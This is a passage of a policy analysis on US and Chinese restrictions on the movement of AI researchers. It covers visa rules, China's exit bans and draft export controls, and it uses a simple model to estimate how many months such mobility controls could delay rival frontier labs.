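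The closest thing to a staff ban is the GATE Act, a bill to limit access to the Energy Department's national laboratories for people from hostile countries. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee have pointed to more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year. These laboratories do nuclear and basic scientific research for the government, so the bill wouldn't affect a Chinese engineer at OpenAI or Google.

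### Other ways to reach the same people

Chinese companies can legally avoid most of these limits, most simply by hiring researchers in the United States. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have all employed AI staff in West Coast offices. An engineer who leaves a US lab for one of these offices doesn't cross a border, and one who already holds an H-1B visa can change employers without re-entering the lottery. The engineer can then talk to colleagues in Beijing every day.

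The US-persons rule of 2022 covers work on advanced chips, so it wouldn't stop an American or a green-card holder from remotely advising a Chinese lab on how to train a model. Other export rules might, if the advice included controlled technology or the lab were on a trade blacklist, but officials would first have to find out about the advice.

Researchers whom the United States turns away can also work elsewhere. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* notes that Canada, Britain and Australia have made it easier for foreign researchers to come. Several US labs have offices in London, where a Chinese researcher could learn much the same things as in San Francisco and then go home. US visa rules don't apply there, although export rules can cover a US lab's technology abroad, and the order to Anthropic covered foreigners "wherever located".

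Finally, Chinese labs can hire people who never left China, as DeepSeek mostly has. US immigration law cannot prevent this, and the pool of potential hires grows whenever a graduate decides that a US visa isn't worth the trouble. Beijing is also trying to attract more people from abroad. The Straits Times describes a new Chinese visa for scientists and generous research grants, introduced while the Trump administration was making it harder for US companies to hire foreign researchers.

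### How much US labs depend on Chinese researchers

Any limit on Chinese researchers also limits a large part of the US AI workforce. CSET estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to Just Security. The usual source for the Chinese share is the Global AI Talent Tracker from the Paulson Institute, a US think tank. It samples researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference and sorts them by where they earned their first degree.

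The tracker's best-known figure is 38%, but writers use it in different ways. Just Security gives it as the share of all authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences who studied in China. That is hard to reconcile with the 47% for 2022 that Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* takes from the same tracker. The 38% more likely describes researchers at US institutions in 2022, which is how people usually quote it. On that reading, the two editions of the tracker fit together well. The figures for 2019 and the US share for 2022 come from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the fourth row, like the last figure for 2022, follows from the others by arithmetic:

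| Leading researchers in the NeurIPS sample | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| First degree from China, among those at US institutions | 27% | 38% |
| First degree from China and working in the US, as a share of everyone | 16% | 16% |
| Working in the US, as a share of those with a first degree from China | 56% | 34% |

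The share of leading China-educated researchers employed in the United States fell from more than half to about a third, because the number who stayed in China grew so quickly. Yet over the same period US institutions came to depend more on this group, because researchers educated everywhere else fell from 43% to 26% of the whole sample.

Just Security also says 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work in the United States, but this is almost certainly wrong. Applied to the 2022 figures, it would mean four in five leading researchers at US institutions had studied in China, which is more than CSET's estimate for all foreigners combined.

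These numbers cover people who publish conference papers, and companies don't publish figures for their own staff. The country where someone took their first degree is also only a rough guide to nationality. Brookings points out that counting this way misses Chinese students who went to US universities at 18, and it includes many people who have since become US citizens or permanent residents. Visa and deemed-export rules no longer apply to those people, so a ban on Chinese citizens would probably remove less than 38% of the leading researchers at US institutions, though possibly a large share of the younger ones.

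They would be difficult to replace from elsewhere. According to the Brookings figures, India sends the United States more students than China does but produced only 5% of leading AI researchers in 2022, while Americans made up 18%.

### The case that the limits backfire

The Quincy Institute, which favours a less confrontational foreign policy, makes the fullest version of this argument. It describes the United States as a system that captures talent. Universities attract able students from China, laboratories use their labour while they study, and companies then keep most of them for their best working years. Chinese labs gain only from the few who go home, so a limit that discourages all these students hurts the United States more than it hurts China.

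Stay rates support the first part of this. Of the Chinese citizens who earned US doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019, 83% were still in the United States in 2023. Among earlier graduates, 85% to 95% were still there after five years. Quincy also reports that more than 750,000 college-educated workers of Chinese origin live in the United States, and that Chinese citizens made up nearly a quarter of the science and engineering graduates on temporary work permits in 2023.

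Suppose the United States turns away 100 Chinese students who would otherwise have earned doctorates there. At the latest stay rate, 83 of them would still have been in the country about five years after graduating, so the United States loses those 83 researchers. About 11 of the other 17 would have gone to China, if they behaved like the Chinese-born scientists who have left the United States since 2018, two-thirds of whom went there. China loses those 11 returnees but keeps some of the 100 at home. If half of the 100 end up working in China, the refusal harms Chinese research only if one returnee is worth more than four or five researchers trained in China.

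A few returnees may matter far more than the average. In an invented example, ten returnees each contribute as much as one and a half researchers trained at home, while an eleventh contributes as much as 40 because she ran a team at a frontier lab. China would then lose the equivalent of 55 researchers and keep 50. The case for turning students away depends on people like the eleventh returnee, but a visa officer could not identify her when she applied for a student visa at 22.

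Quincy also argues that suspicion drives out people who are already in the United States. It cites Stanford research which found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by about 75% after 2018, the year the China Initiative began. In a survey of US scientists of Chinese descent, 42% felt that the government had racially profiled them. Chinese universities were also becoming richer and better over the same years, so the campaign can't be responsible for the whole rise in departures. The rise also covers all sciences, and little of this evidence concerns AI labs. Quincy lists 19 scientists who left for China in 2024 and 2025, mostly mathematicians, chemists and biologists, and gives AI as the field of only one.

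New international student numbers in the US fell by 18% to 228,123 in the 2025–26 academic year, according to a UA.News report on the annual Open Doors count. Among universities that reported a decline, 88% blamed visa procedures and 70% blamed travel restrictions. Almost all of the drop in graduate numbers was among master's students, down 22%, while doctoral numbers rose by 3%. Frontier labs recruit many of their researchers from doctoral programmes, so the tighter rules hadn't yet reduced their main source of foreign staff. The count covers all nationalities, and Indian graduate numbers fell by 34%, so it doesn't show what happened to Chinese students.

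Some of the damage may come later. The number of foreign graduates on temporary work permits rose 14%, to 335,785, because these graduates arrived in earlier years. If fewer students start master's degrees now, fewer graduates will be seeking jobs in two or three years. Fortune estimates that universities are also losing $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion in tuition, some of which helps fund the departments that train doctoral students.

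The weak part of Quincy's argument is the comparison with China. Quincy claims that limits hurt the United States more than China, and that they push China to build its own research system faster. Both claims are plausible, but Quincy measures neither. China was spending heavily on its universities long before 2018, and it would probably have continued even without US visa refusals.

### The case for limits

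Supporters of limits reply that researchers also gain talent at the labs they join. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* argues that access to the best mentors, large amounts of compute, private datasets and frontier models makes researchers better, so employers should seriously consider the risk that someone will leave when deciding whom to train. High stay rates are not very reassuring if the most capable people are the most likely to leave, and among Chinese scientists in the United States, the strongest performers did become slightly more likely to return to China.

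The Australian article understates its case when it says that nobody prominent has publicly moved from a Western AI company to a Chinese one. Yao had already joined Tencent from OpenAI, and Wu Yonghui had gone from Google to ByteDance. The article's best example is Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to lead a lavishly funded AI institute in Beijing. He had spent decades in US universities, so he is the kind of returnee that supporters of limits worry about. But it also says that his ideas were marginal in the United States and that his background had made people suspicious of him there, so stricter limits might only have sent him home sooner.

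The two sides disagree in large part because they are talking about different people. Quincy mainly defends students and university researchers, most of whom will never see a frontier lab's secrets. The senators and the supporters of vetting are worried about a few hundred or a few thousand people who can copy model weights or know how the latest training run worked. Quincy accepts tighter controls on clearly sensitive work, as long as officials judge the project and the person and don't exclude people for their nationality alone. Just Security proposes nearly the same approach inside companies.

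Limits on this smaller group make more sense than student bans. They act within months, leave most Chinese researchers free to work, and protect the knowledge a rival would want. But they may exclude some of a lab's best people. If a lab keeps its Chinese engineers away from its newest models, the most ambitious will probably leave first, and Chinese companies will be glad to hire them.

The Australian article proposes softer terms for people whose training the public has paid for. They could agree to wait before joining certain employers, repay their training costs if they leave early, or report where they work afterwards. These terms suit a government scholarship better than a job at a private lab that pays its own staff, and they would be difficult to enforce abroad. If someone breaks the agreement and moves to Beijing, the main sanction left is to refuse them another US visa, which also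 keeps out anyone who might have wanted to return.

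## What China's limits on its own researchers do

In March 2025 Chinese officials were advising leading AI researchers not to visit the United States. Eighteen months later they were telling some AI executives that their spouses and children needed approval before going abroad. Beijing has published its regulations on investment, borders and technology exports but not the approval requirements, which outsiders know about only from journalists and their mostly unnamed sources.

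| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to AI founders and researchers not to visit the US | Wall Street Journal report |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek staff hand in their passports | Press reports |
| March 2026 | Ban on two Manus founders leaving China | Three unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times |
| April 2026 | Order to MiroMind to keep staff and research in China | Unnamed sources in the Washington Post |
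| May 2026 | Approval requirement for travel at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private firms | Unnamed sources at Bloomberg |
| 1 July 2026 | Rules on outbound investment, including staff sent abroad | Published regulation |
| 15 September 2026 | Rules on exit bans for breaches of technology controls | Published regulation |
| 28 September 2026 | Approval requirement reaches some families | Unnamed sources at Bloomberg; the industry ministry did not reply |
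| 16 October 2026 | Proposed export controls on frontier AI | Published draft |

### From advice to approval

*China is increasingly keeping its best AI talent to itself* (Park, 2026) dates the Journal's report of the travel advice to March 2025. DeepSeek staff began handing in passports at about the same time, shortly after the company released R1. Officials worried about leaks, and The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that they also feared the United States might detain an executive as diplomatic leverage.

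The first case with named people involved Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. It was founded in China in 2022 and soon moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for $2 billion, and China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine the deal. In March the state planning agency summoned two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave the country, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, which relays the Financial Times. Nobody had charged them, and Meta said the deal complied with the law.

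In April the government ordered the companies to undo the sale. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) cites an August report in the Financial Times that Beijing planned to lift the travel ban once they had done so. The ban therefore seems to have been a way to hold two people while officials dealt with the company.

The evidence on MiroMind, an AI start-up founded by the billionaire Chen Tianqiao, is thinner. According to an April Washington Post headline carried by the news aggregator Ben's Bites, authorities ordered the company not to send talent and research out of China. But AESOP Academy (2026), summarising the same newspaper's coverage, says that MiroMind pulled its remaining staff out of China and moved to Singapore and Redwood City, California. Either the staff left before the order or the order didn't stop them. MiroMind later suspended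 services in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to OODA Loop's *Tech billionaire Chen Tianqiao’s MiroMind halts China services*.

Accounts of Bloomberg's May report also differ. The Next Web describes top researchers surrendering their passports to their employers. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) describes a requirement to get official approval, and notes that nobody has said whether seniority or role decides who is covered. Both could be true, since an employer that holds someone's passport can enforce an approval rule without involving the border police. In an article carried by India's Business Standard, Bloomberg reported that by September officials had notified several people about their families and planned to add more names over time.

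### What the published rules cover

An expert banned from leaving China can still give advice from home, and the outbound-investment rules address that gap. Article 13, as translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, stops investors, whether people or companies, from transferring controlled technology by posting technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging training. Controlled technology here means technology whose export China already prohibits or restricts. The article covers a start-up that opens a Singapore office and sends its core team there, but probably not an engineer who resigns and joins a US lab.

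Commentators disagree about how much the outbound-investment rules change. Tracking People's Daily says they give Beijing sweeping authority that it could also use as political leverage, for instance against a Western company that depends on skilled Chinese staff. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia points out that the rules create no new approval system for exports and mostly consolidate existing duties. Personal fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for a manager who is responsible for a prohibited investment and refuses to undo it.

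The exit rules of September impose a heavier personal penalty. According to the text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other central departments can stop citizens from leaving if their violations of export control or technology trade rules may endanger industrial or technological security. These bans have no fixed term, while bans for illegal border crossing or crimes abroad against national security last six months to three years. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security.

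The reach of China's exit rules depends largely on whether the government can ban people from leaving when they have not broken a specific law. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control centre, interprets the rules in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever there is a threat to national security, even without such a breach. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers in China, read them more narrowly. They say the government needs an actual violation, can't ban someone merely because of their job or employer, and has not created a general system of exit approval. The wording supports Song and Guan, though its list of relevant rules ends with "other regulations", which leaves room for additions. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how Beijing uses this latitude only from actual cases (*China imposes travel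 curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

What counts as a breach may soon widen. The October draft would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training techniques of a model that meets any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets them out:

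- at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute, which no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached by 20 October;
- at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had;
- a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

If the draft becomes law, an engineer who takes a leading lab's training code to a foreign employer could break the export rules, and officials could use that breach to justify an exit ban. Skills are harder to classify than code. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology, so a cautious employer may refuse trips that the law allows.

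### What US labs lose

Meta has had the clearest loss so far. It agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus and now has neither the company nor its team. But Manus is known for agents, not for training frontier models, so the order had little effect on Meta's frontier research.

There are only indirect signs of the other losses, and the press coverage of the curbs doesn't estimate them. The Next Web cites an 89% fall since 2017 in the movement of AI talent to the United States. The curbs began in 2025, so they can't have caused that fall, and the figure as given isn't limited to people from China.

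US labs recruit most of their Chinese researchers through graduate school, while the curbs target people who already hold important jobs in China. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* describes a Carnegie China study of 10,280 researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference. It found that top Chinese researchers did their postgraduate study most often in China, followed by the United States. The reported curbs would not stop a new graduate in Beijing from starting a doctorate in California. Direct moves from a Chinese lab to a US one appear to be rare. The Hoover Institution's 2025 study of DeepSeek's authors found only one with a Google affiliation.

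Having to get approval for short trips matters more to Chinese researchers than to US labs. At a conference, a researcher from Hangzhou might explain why a setting in a published recipe matters, or which alternatives failed. If that researcher can't travel, a US researcher can still read the paper, download the model and arrange a video call, although the Chinese researcher may be more guarded on a call that an employer could monitor. The boycott after the First World War did far more damage because it held up journals as well as people.

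Knowledge of Chinese methods mostly reaches US labs through papers and open weights, which travel limits don't affect. Suppose a DeepSeek engineer could show a US lab how to get the same result with 10% less compute. At 3.25 months of progress per doubling of compute, that would be worth about half a month of progress. If Beijing kept the engineer at home, the US lab would miss out on the saving only until DeepSeek published the method or the lab's own staff worked it out.

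The October draft could reduce this flow more than any travel rule, but as written it exempts open-source technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for some other open-source exports. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to release large models before the rules become final. Colville asks in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* whether automatic licensing will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control open models. If officials began refusing licences, US engineers would lose much of what they now learn for free.

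### Why a researcher abroad might not go back

A researcher in California who is offered a senior post in Beijing has to consider that it may make them important enough for the approval list, which could stop them from leaving China for another job if the post disappoints them. Living abroad isn't full protection, since the Manus founders were based in Singapore and lost their freedom to travel when they went to Beijing for a meeting. The family rule makes such a post even less attractive to anyone whose spouse works abroad or whose children study there.

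Several new arrivals in Singapore told Hindustan Times that the reported limits on relatives were a reason not to return, and one called life in China "suffocating", but they are a handful of people who had already chosen to leave. Alexander Yen, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites the older precedent of the scientists Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian, who went home after 1949 to work on China's weapons programmes and were both persecuted during the Cultural Revolution.

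On the other hand, senior researchers are still moving to China. In July 2026, two months after Bloomberg's report, Tencent announced that Yonglong Tian had joined from OpenAI, though he may have accepted the job before the report. The family rule is even newer, and researchers who decide against returning leave no record, so they can't be counted.

China's curbs could noticeably deter researchers abroad from returning and still work for Beijing. Recruiters count about 30 senior AI researchers returning each year. Suppose the curbs deter a fifth of them, or six people. The Next Web expects the controls to reach several thousand researchers in China. If the number is 3,000, the curbs would make up for that loss in headcount by keeping six people, or one in 500, who would otherwise have left that year. If a returnee from a US frontier lab is worth five people without that experience, the curbs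 would have to keep 30, or one in 100, which is still not many. The fifth and the factor of five are invented, but the calculation shows that Beijing could gain people overall while losing some of those who know most about how US labs work.

Bloomberg suggests the curbs may also push some engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. Someone who leaves at 23 brings a US lab fewer Chinese secrets than someone who leaves at 35, but gives it more years of work. Hindustan Times describes founders who likewise leave early, arriving in Singapore with little more than an idea and giving up Chinese grants so that they can build outside China from the start. Others divide ownership among Chinese citizens and foreigners, or keep their engineers in China and the company elsewhere.

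### Bans and offers

Beijing's defenders can argue that its rules are narrow. The exit regulation has only 19 articles, most of them on subjects like tourists' safety, foreign visitors and visa agents. Its technology clause applies only if there has been a breach. The commerce ministry says the proposed export controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The US government also requires employers to get licences before they give Chinese citizens access to some technology.

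That defence works for the published rules but not for the passport collections and approval lists, which apply even without a breach and which The Next Web describes as an exit ban without judicial review. Song and Guan distinguish a formal ban, which the border police enforce, from an organisation's internal procedures for approving trips and holding documents. For a researcher whose employer has the passport, the difference is mostly paperwork, except that a formal ban comes with a right to appeal.

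Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in retaining talent, Nusca reports. The record of returnees supports him, since most went back for a bigger job than they had in the United States. But many founders want American money, and in April Chinese officials told Moonshot, ByteDance and others to refuse US capital unless they had clearance. One company in Singapore thinks investors would value it at ten to 15 times as much in America as in China. State grants can't match that, and shares in MiniMax and Zhipu have fallen by 91% and 85% from their highs this year, so founders would have reasons to leave even without travel limits.

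Ma is probably right about the workforce as a whole. A ban makes more sense for the few people who know an unpublished method that rivals want, because it takes effect immediately and no offer is certain to persuade them to stay. Beijing's list is growing beyond that group, and each addition makes it more likely that the next talented engineer will leave before being added.

### Whether the limits could slow US labs

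China's limits on its own researchers can hardly slow US frontier AI progress at present. US labs lead Chinese labs by about seven months, have many times the compute and can study the best Chinese models directly. The limits keep a small number of people from leaving, and their most useful ideas usually become public anyway. This probably delays US progress by less than a month. The limits could also lengthen the US lead if they discourage researchers from returning to China or cut Chinese researchers off from useful contact abroad.

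The limits would matter more if Chinese labs took the lead in some important method and stopped publishing it. US labs would then want to hire the people who knew it, and an exit ban could keep the method from them for months. The limits would also matter more if Beijing stopped new graduates from leaving. US labs would lose a major source of staff, although they would feel the loss only after several years. China would also lose the skills that graduates learn abroad and bring home. The published rules don't bar new graduates from leaving, and the reported lists cover only people who are already prominent and some of their families.

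## How much delay mobility controls could buy

The simple model below estimates how many months US limits on researcher mobility could delay Chinese labs. It is an illustration with rounded inputs, not a published or fitted estimate, and is mainly useful for showing which assumptions change the answer.

### A model of the lag

A Chinese lab that wants to match a US model has to wait a time *D* for the know-how to arrive. It also needs a fixed time *F*, mostly for the training run, that know-how can't shorten. Its lag is *L* = *F* + *D*. Epoch AI reports an average lag of seven months and allows three months for a training run. Using these figures for *L* and *F* leaves four months for *D*.

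If the channels can replace one another, their contributions add up, and *D* is the amount of know-how a lab needs divided by the total rate at which it comes in. Let *s* be the people's share of that inflow and *e* the fraction of the people's part that a control stops. The inflow falls to 1 − *es* of its old level, so the waiting time becomes

*D*′ = *D* / (1 − *es*)

If people carry 30% of the know-how and a control stops half of that, the inflow falls by 15% and *D* rises from 4 months to 4/0.85, or about 4.7. Chinese labs then trail by 7.7 months instead of 7, so the control adds about three weeks.

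| People's share (*s*) | Fraction stopped (*e*) | Fall in inflow | New *D*, months | Added delay, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 4.04 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 100% | 75% | 16 | 12 |

The record of returnees supports an estimate that people carry 5% to 30% of the know-how, so the last two rows go beyond the evidence. To add even one month of delay, a control has to cut the inflow of know-how by 20%, which even a perfect control can't do if people carry less than that. An extra year would require a 75% cut, and DeepSeek's success with few returnees makes it very unlikely that people carry that much.

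Most real controls would stop less than half of researchers' moves. After Michigan began to enforce non-compete clauses, about four-fifths of inventors' job moves still happened. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may limit what people disclose but don't stop methods and general insights from spreading when people change jobs. If *e* is 20% and the people's share is 5% to 30%, the delay is one to eight days.

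### When the other channels narrow

The same control adds more delay when less know-how arrives through other channels. Suppose that 30 of 100 units of inflow come from people, and that the other 70 are halved to 35. That leaves 65 units, so *D* rises to 4/0.65, or about 6.15 months, before any limit on researchers. Stopping half of the inflow from people removes another 15 units and raises *D* to 8 months. The control now adds about 1.85 months, compared with 0.7 when the other channels were open.

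Halving every other channel would include halving what Chinese labs learn from papers and open weights, which nobody has come close to doing. The clampdown of late 2026 mainly affects distillation and rented chips. A mix in which people supply one unit of know-how, distillation three and everything else two is closer to that situation. With this mix, stopping half of what people supply adds 0.4 months of delay, or 1.3 months if US labs first cut distillation by 90%. Limits on researcher mobility therefore add very little delay unless a country's labs have already protected their models.

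### What the controlling country loses

If limits on researchers slow US labs by 2%, those labs lose 0.72 months of progress over 36 months. That cancels the 0.7 months gained by stopping half of a 30% share. The loss also keeps growing for as long as the labs work more slowly, while the gain levels off. The table shows how much of their own pace US labs could lose before the gain disappears:

| Control | Gain, months | Break-even loss of pace over 12 months | Over 36 months |
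|---|---|---|---|
| Stops half of a 10% share | 0.2 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Stops half of a 30% share | 0.7 | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Stops half of a 30% share, with other channels halved | 1.85 | 15% | 5.1% |
| Stops 80% of a 50% share | 2.7 | 22% | 7.4% |

No one has measured how much a frontier lab slows down when it loses staff. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a race between two AI powers, assumes that a lab must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. As a rough guide, if staff have the same diminishing returns, a lab that loses 4% of its research capacity loses 2% of its pace. About 38% of leading researchers at US institutions took their first degree in China, so losing roughly one in ten of them would be enough to cause that slowdown. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, Simon (2026) in effect expects the loss to exceed the gain.

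Subtracting the whole 0.72 months is too much, however, because it assumes that Chinese labs would not slow down when US labs do. Labs that copy the leader tend to slow down with it. In ChinaTalk's example, US labs hold back new models for an extra six months. Chinese labs would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between them might hardly change.

Gan's model can be used to estimate how large this effect could be. Each month the follower gains *a* from its own research and closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. If the leader moves at a steady speed *v*, the lag settles at (1 − *a*/*v*)/*δ* months. Gan assumes that the lag is initially six months and that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If the leader's speed is constant, these figures imply that *a*/*v* is 0.20 and *δ* is 0.13. Slowing the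 leader by 2% would then shrink its lead by only 0.03 months.

By the end of the three years, US labs would still reach each level of capability 0.72 months late, and users of their models would wait longer. But US labs would keep almost all of their lead, because Chinese labs would be late too. The lead would shrink by close to the full 0.72 months only if Chinese labs progress mostly through their own research.

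### If people are needed to use the other channels

The formula for *D*′ assumes that a paper or a batch of distilled data is as useful to a lab without experienced staff as to a lab with them. Studies of inventors suggest otherwise. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites research showing that limits on mobility affect how well firms absorb outside knowledge, which would include knowledge from papers.

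Suppose people and the other channels partly depend on each other, so that inflow is *P*^0.3 × *O*^0.7, where *P* is what people bring and *O* is what everything else brings. Halving *P* then cuts the inflow by 19% and adds 0.9 months. In the extreme case, where each hire can unlock only a fixed amount of outside know-how, halving *P* halves the whole inflow. *D* then doubles to eight months, so the delay is four months instead of 0.7.

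The extreme case fits a new field with few experts. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025) describes one such field, early computer weather forecasting. Progress was rapid and depended on a small group of talented people, and moves like the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby's to Sweden helped determine where the field developed. Chinese AI is well past that stage, as DeepSeek's mostly domestic staff shows.

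A lab with plenty of experienced staff can lose a few potential hires and still make full use of the papers it reads. For the leading Chinese labs, a delay of 0.7 to 0.9 months is therefore more plausible than four months, provided the 30% share is right.

### The rival's own research

The formula is also flawed at the other extreme. If a control stopped the whole inflow, *D* would be infinite, yet a Chinese lab cut off from the world would still gain know-how from its own research.

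ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would trail by 13 to 14 months if they could no longer follow US labs at all. If *F* is three months, *D* is about 10.5 months, which implies that their own research supplies about 38% of what they need. If people carry 30% of the remaining 62%, rather than 30% of the total, stopping half of them adds 0.4 months of delay instead of 0.7.

Chinese labs could also do more of this research if they had to. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that rival states probably already have enough hardware for current algorithmic innovation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reports that around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to develop, but adds that researchers need more compute to test whether an idea works at the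 frontier. Engineers who already know the answer are most useful at that stage, so a lab short of chips can't fully replace them.

To make up fully for a control that stops half of a 30% share, Chinese labs would have to increase their inflow from other sources by about a fifth. Some might even benefit from trying. AI Under Heaven compares Chinese AI labs with Soviet engineers who had orders to copy a US chip exactly and remained dependent on other people's inventions. That argument concerns the long run, though, and ByteDance lost ground in the short run when it gave up distillation.

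### How the lag is divided

The gain is proportional to *D*, the part of the lag that comes from missing know-how. When the inflow falls by 15%, the gain is about 18% of *D*. If know-how accounts for four months of a seven-month lag, the gain is 0.7 months, but if it accounts for only two, the gain is 0.35 months.

The estimated delay also depends on which lag is used. With *F* still at three months, stopping half of a 30% share adds 0.35 months to scaling01's backward-looking lag of about five months, and 1.4 months to the forward-looking lag of 11 months. The longer lag is better for estimating how much delay a control could cause from now on, although a chip shortage probably accounts for some of the extra time, and that part belongs in *F*.

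The AI Futures Project thinks almost all of the lag comes from compute. In its scenario, China steals US algorithmic secrets and finished model weights but still trails by three to six months through 2028. If that is right, *D* is close to zero and mobility controls could add almost no delay.

### Why the effect comes late

A limit that starts today affects only future moves. The engineers who have already moved to Chinese labs keep working, and their knowledge loses value gradually. Suppose researchers arrive at a steady rate and a control halves that rate. If the know-how they bring loses half its value every six months, the central estimate for secrets in Cottier's study of GPT-3, most of the effect appears within a year. If it takes three years to lose half its value, as a general skill might, the effect builds much more slowly:

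| Months since the control began | Gain if know-how halves in six months | Gain if know-how halves in three years | Own loss at 2% of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The own loss in the table is for the harsh case, in which Chinese labs don't slow down when US labs do. Even then, a control that protects short-lived secrets has a net benefit for almost three years. A control that tries to keep general skills from a rival never has one, and controls that start with student visas do worst.

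If some refused students stay in China and contribute to research there, the inflow becomes 1 − *es* + *g*, where *g* is their contribution as a fraction of the old inflow. With *es* at 15% and *g* at 5%, the delay falls from 0.7 to 0.4 months. If *g* is larger than *es*, the control speeds up Chinese labs.

### How published estimates compare

Published estimates of delay cover know-how as a whole, or distillation and chips, rather than the movement of people. They still suggest a rough upper limit, because restricting researcher mobility alone can hardly delay a rival longer than closing several channels at once.

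| Source | What the rival loses | Added months |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | A tenth of what it learns from the leader | 0.6 |
| Gan | Half of what it learns from the leader | 2.9 |
| Saif Khan in Hindustan Times | Distillation | Almost 3 to 6 |
| Tom's Hardware | Much of its distillation and rented compute | Up to 3 to 6 |
| ChinaTalk | Every way of following US labs | About 7 |

Gan measures how long a follower would need to catch a leader that had stopped, which differs slightly from the lag. His constant-speed formula for that time is ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* is the ratio of what the follower gets from the leader to what it gets from its own research. If people carry 5% to 30% of what the follower learns from the leader, stopping half of that flow reduces the learning by 2.5% to 15% and adds 0.15 to one month to the catch-up time. The formula overstates the delay from large cuts. When learning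 from the leader halves, it adds more than four months, compared with 2.9 in his full model, where research speeds up over time.

That range is close to the results of *D*/(1 − *es*), but the agreement is weak evidence. Gan took his six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. He points out that his 81% figure for the follower's reliance on the leader is a model output, not a measurement. At constant speed, a four-month lead would imply 94% and an eight-month lead 58%.

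ChinaTalk's seven-month figure covers every channel, including ideas that spread at parties in San Francisco. If people account for 5% to 30% of it, a perfect control on researchers would delay Chinese labs by 0.35 to 2.1 months, assuming the labs did nothing to replace what they lost. A control that stopped half of this transfer would delay them by about 0.2 to 1 month.

Companies with a strong interest in a US lead don't put much weight on researcher talent either. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI. It says Chinese labs already have world-class talent and that compute is what limits them. Anthropic employs many foreign researchers, so it also has a reason not to ask for limits on them.

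### If AI systems do the research

All these estimates assume that human researchers remain the main source of progress. US labs are trying to automate research, and success would affect the value of mobility controls in two opposite ways.

Automating AI research would make each researcher's know-how matter less. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers how governments could enforce an international halt to AI development and concludes that restrictions on human researchers would be "far less effective" once AI systems can automate the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development, few enough for governments to monitor, but it explicitly assumes that humans still do most of the research.

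A model that can do AI research carries much of the relevant skill in its weights. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. A rival that stole such a model, or downloaded an open one, could use it without hiring anyone who built it. The rival's pace would still depend on how many copies it could run, which is why Epoch AI expects automated research to favour the labs with the most compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from automating research so far were perhaps noticeable but not decisive.

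But a month of lead could matter much more when progress is faster. Gan's illustrative scenario lasts 18 months, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of Gan's capability scale and about three to cover the second. By his formulas, a follower 0.7 months behind trails by about 1% of the scale near the start and 19% at the end.

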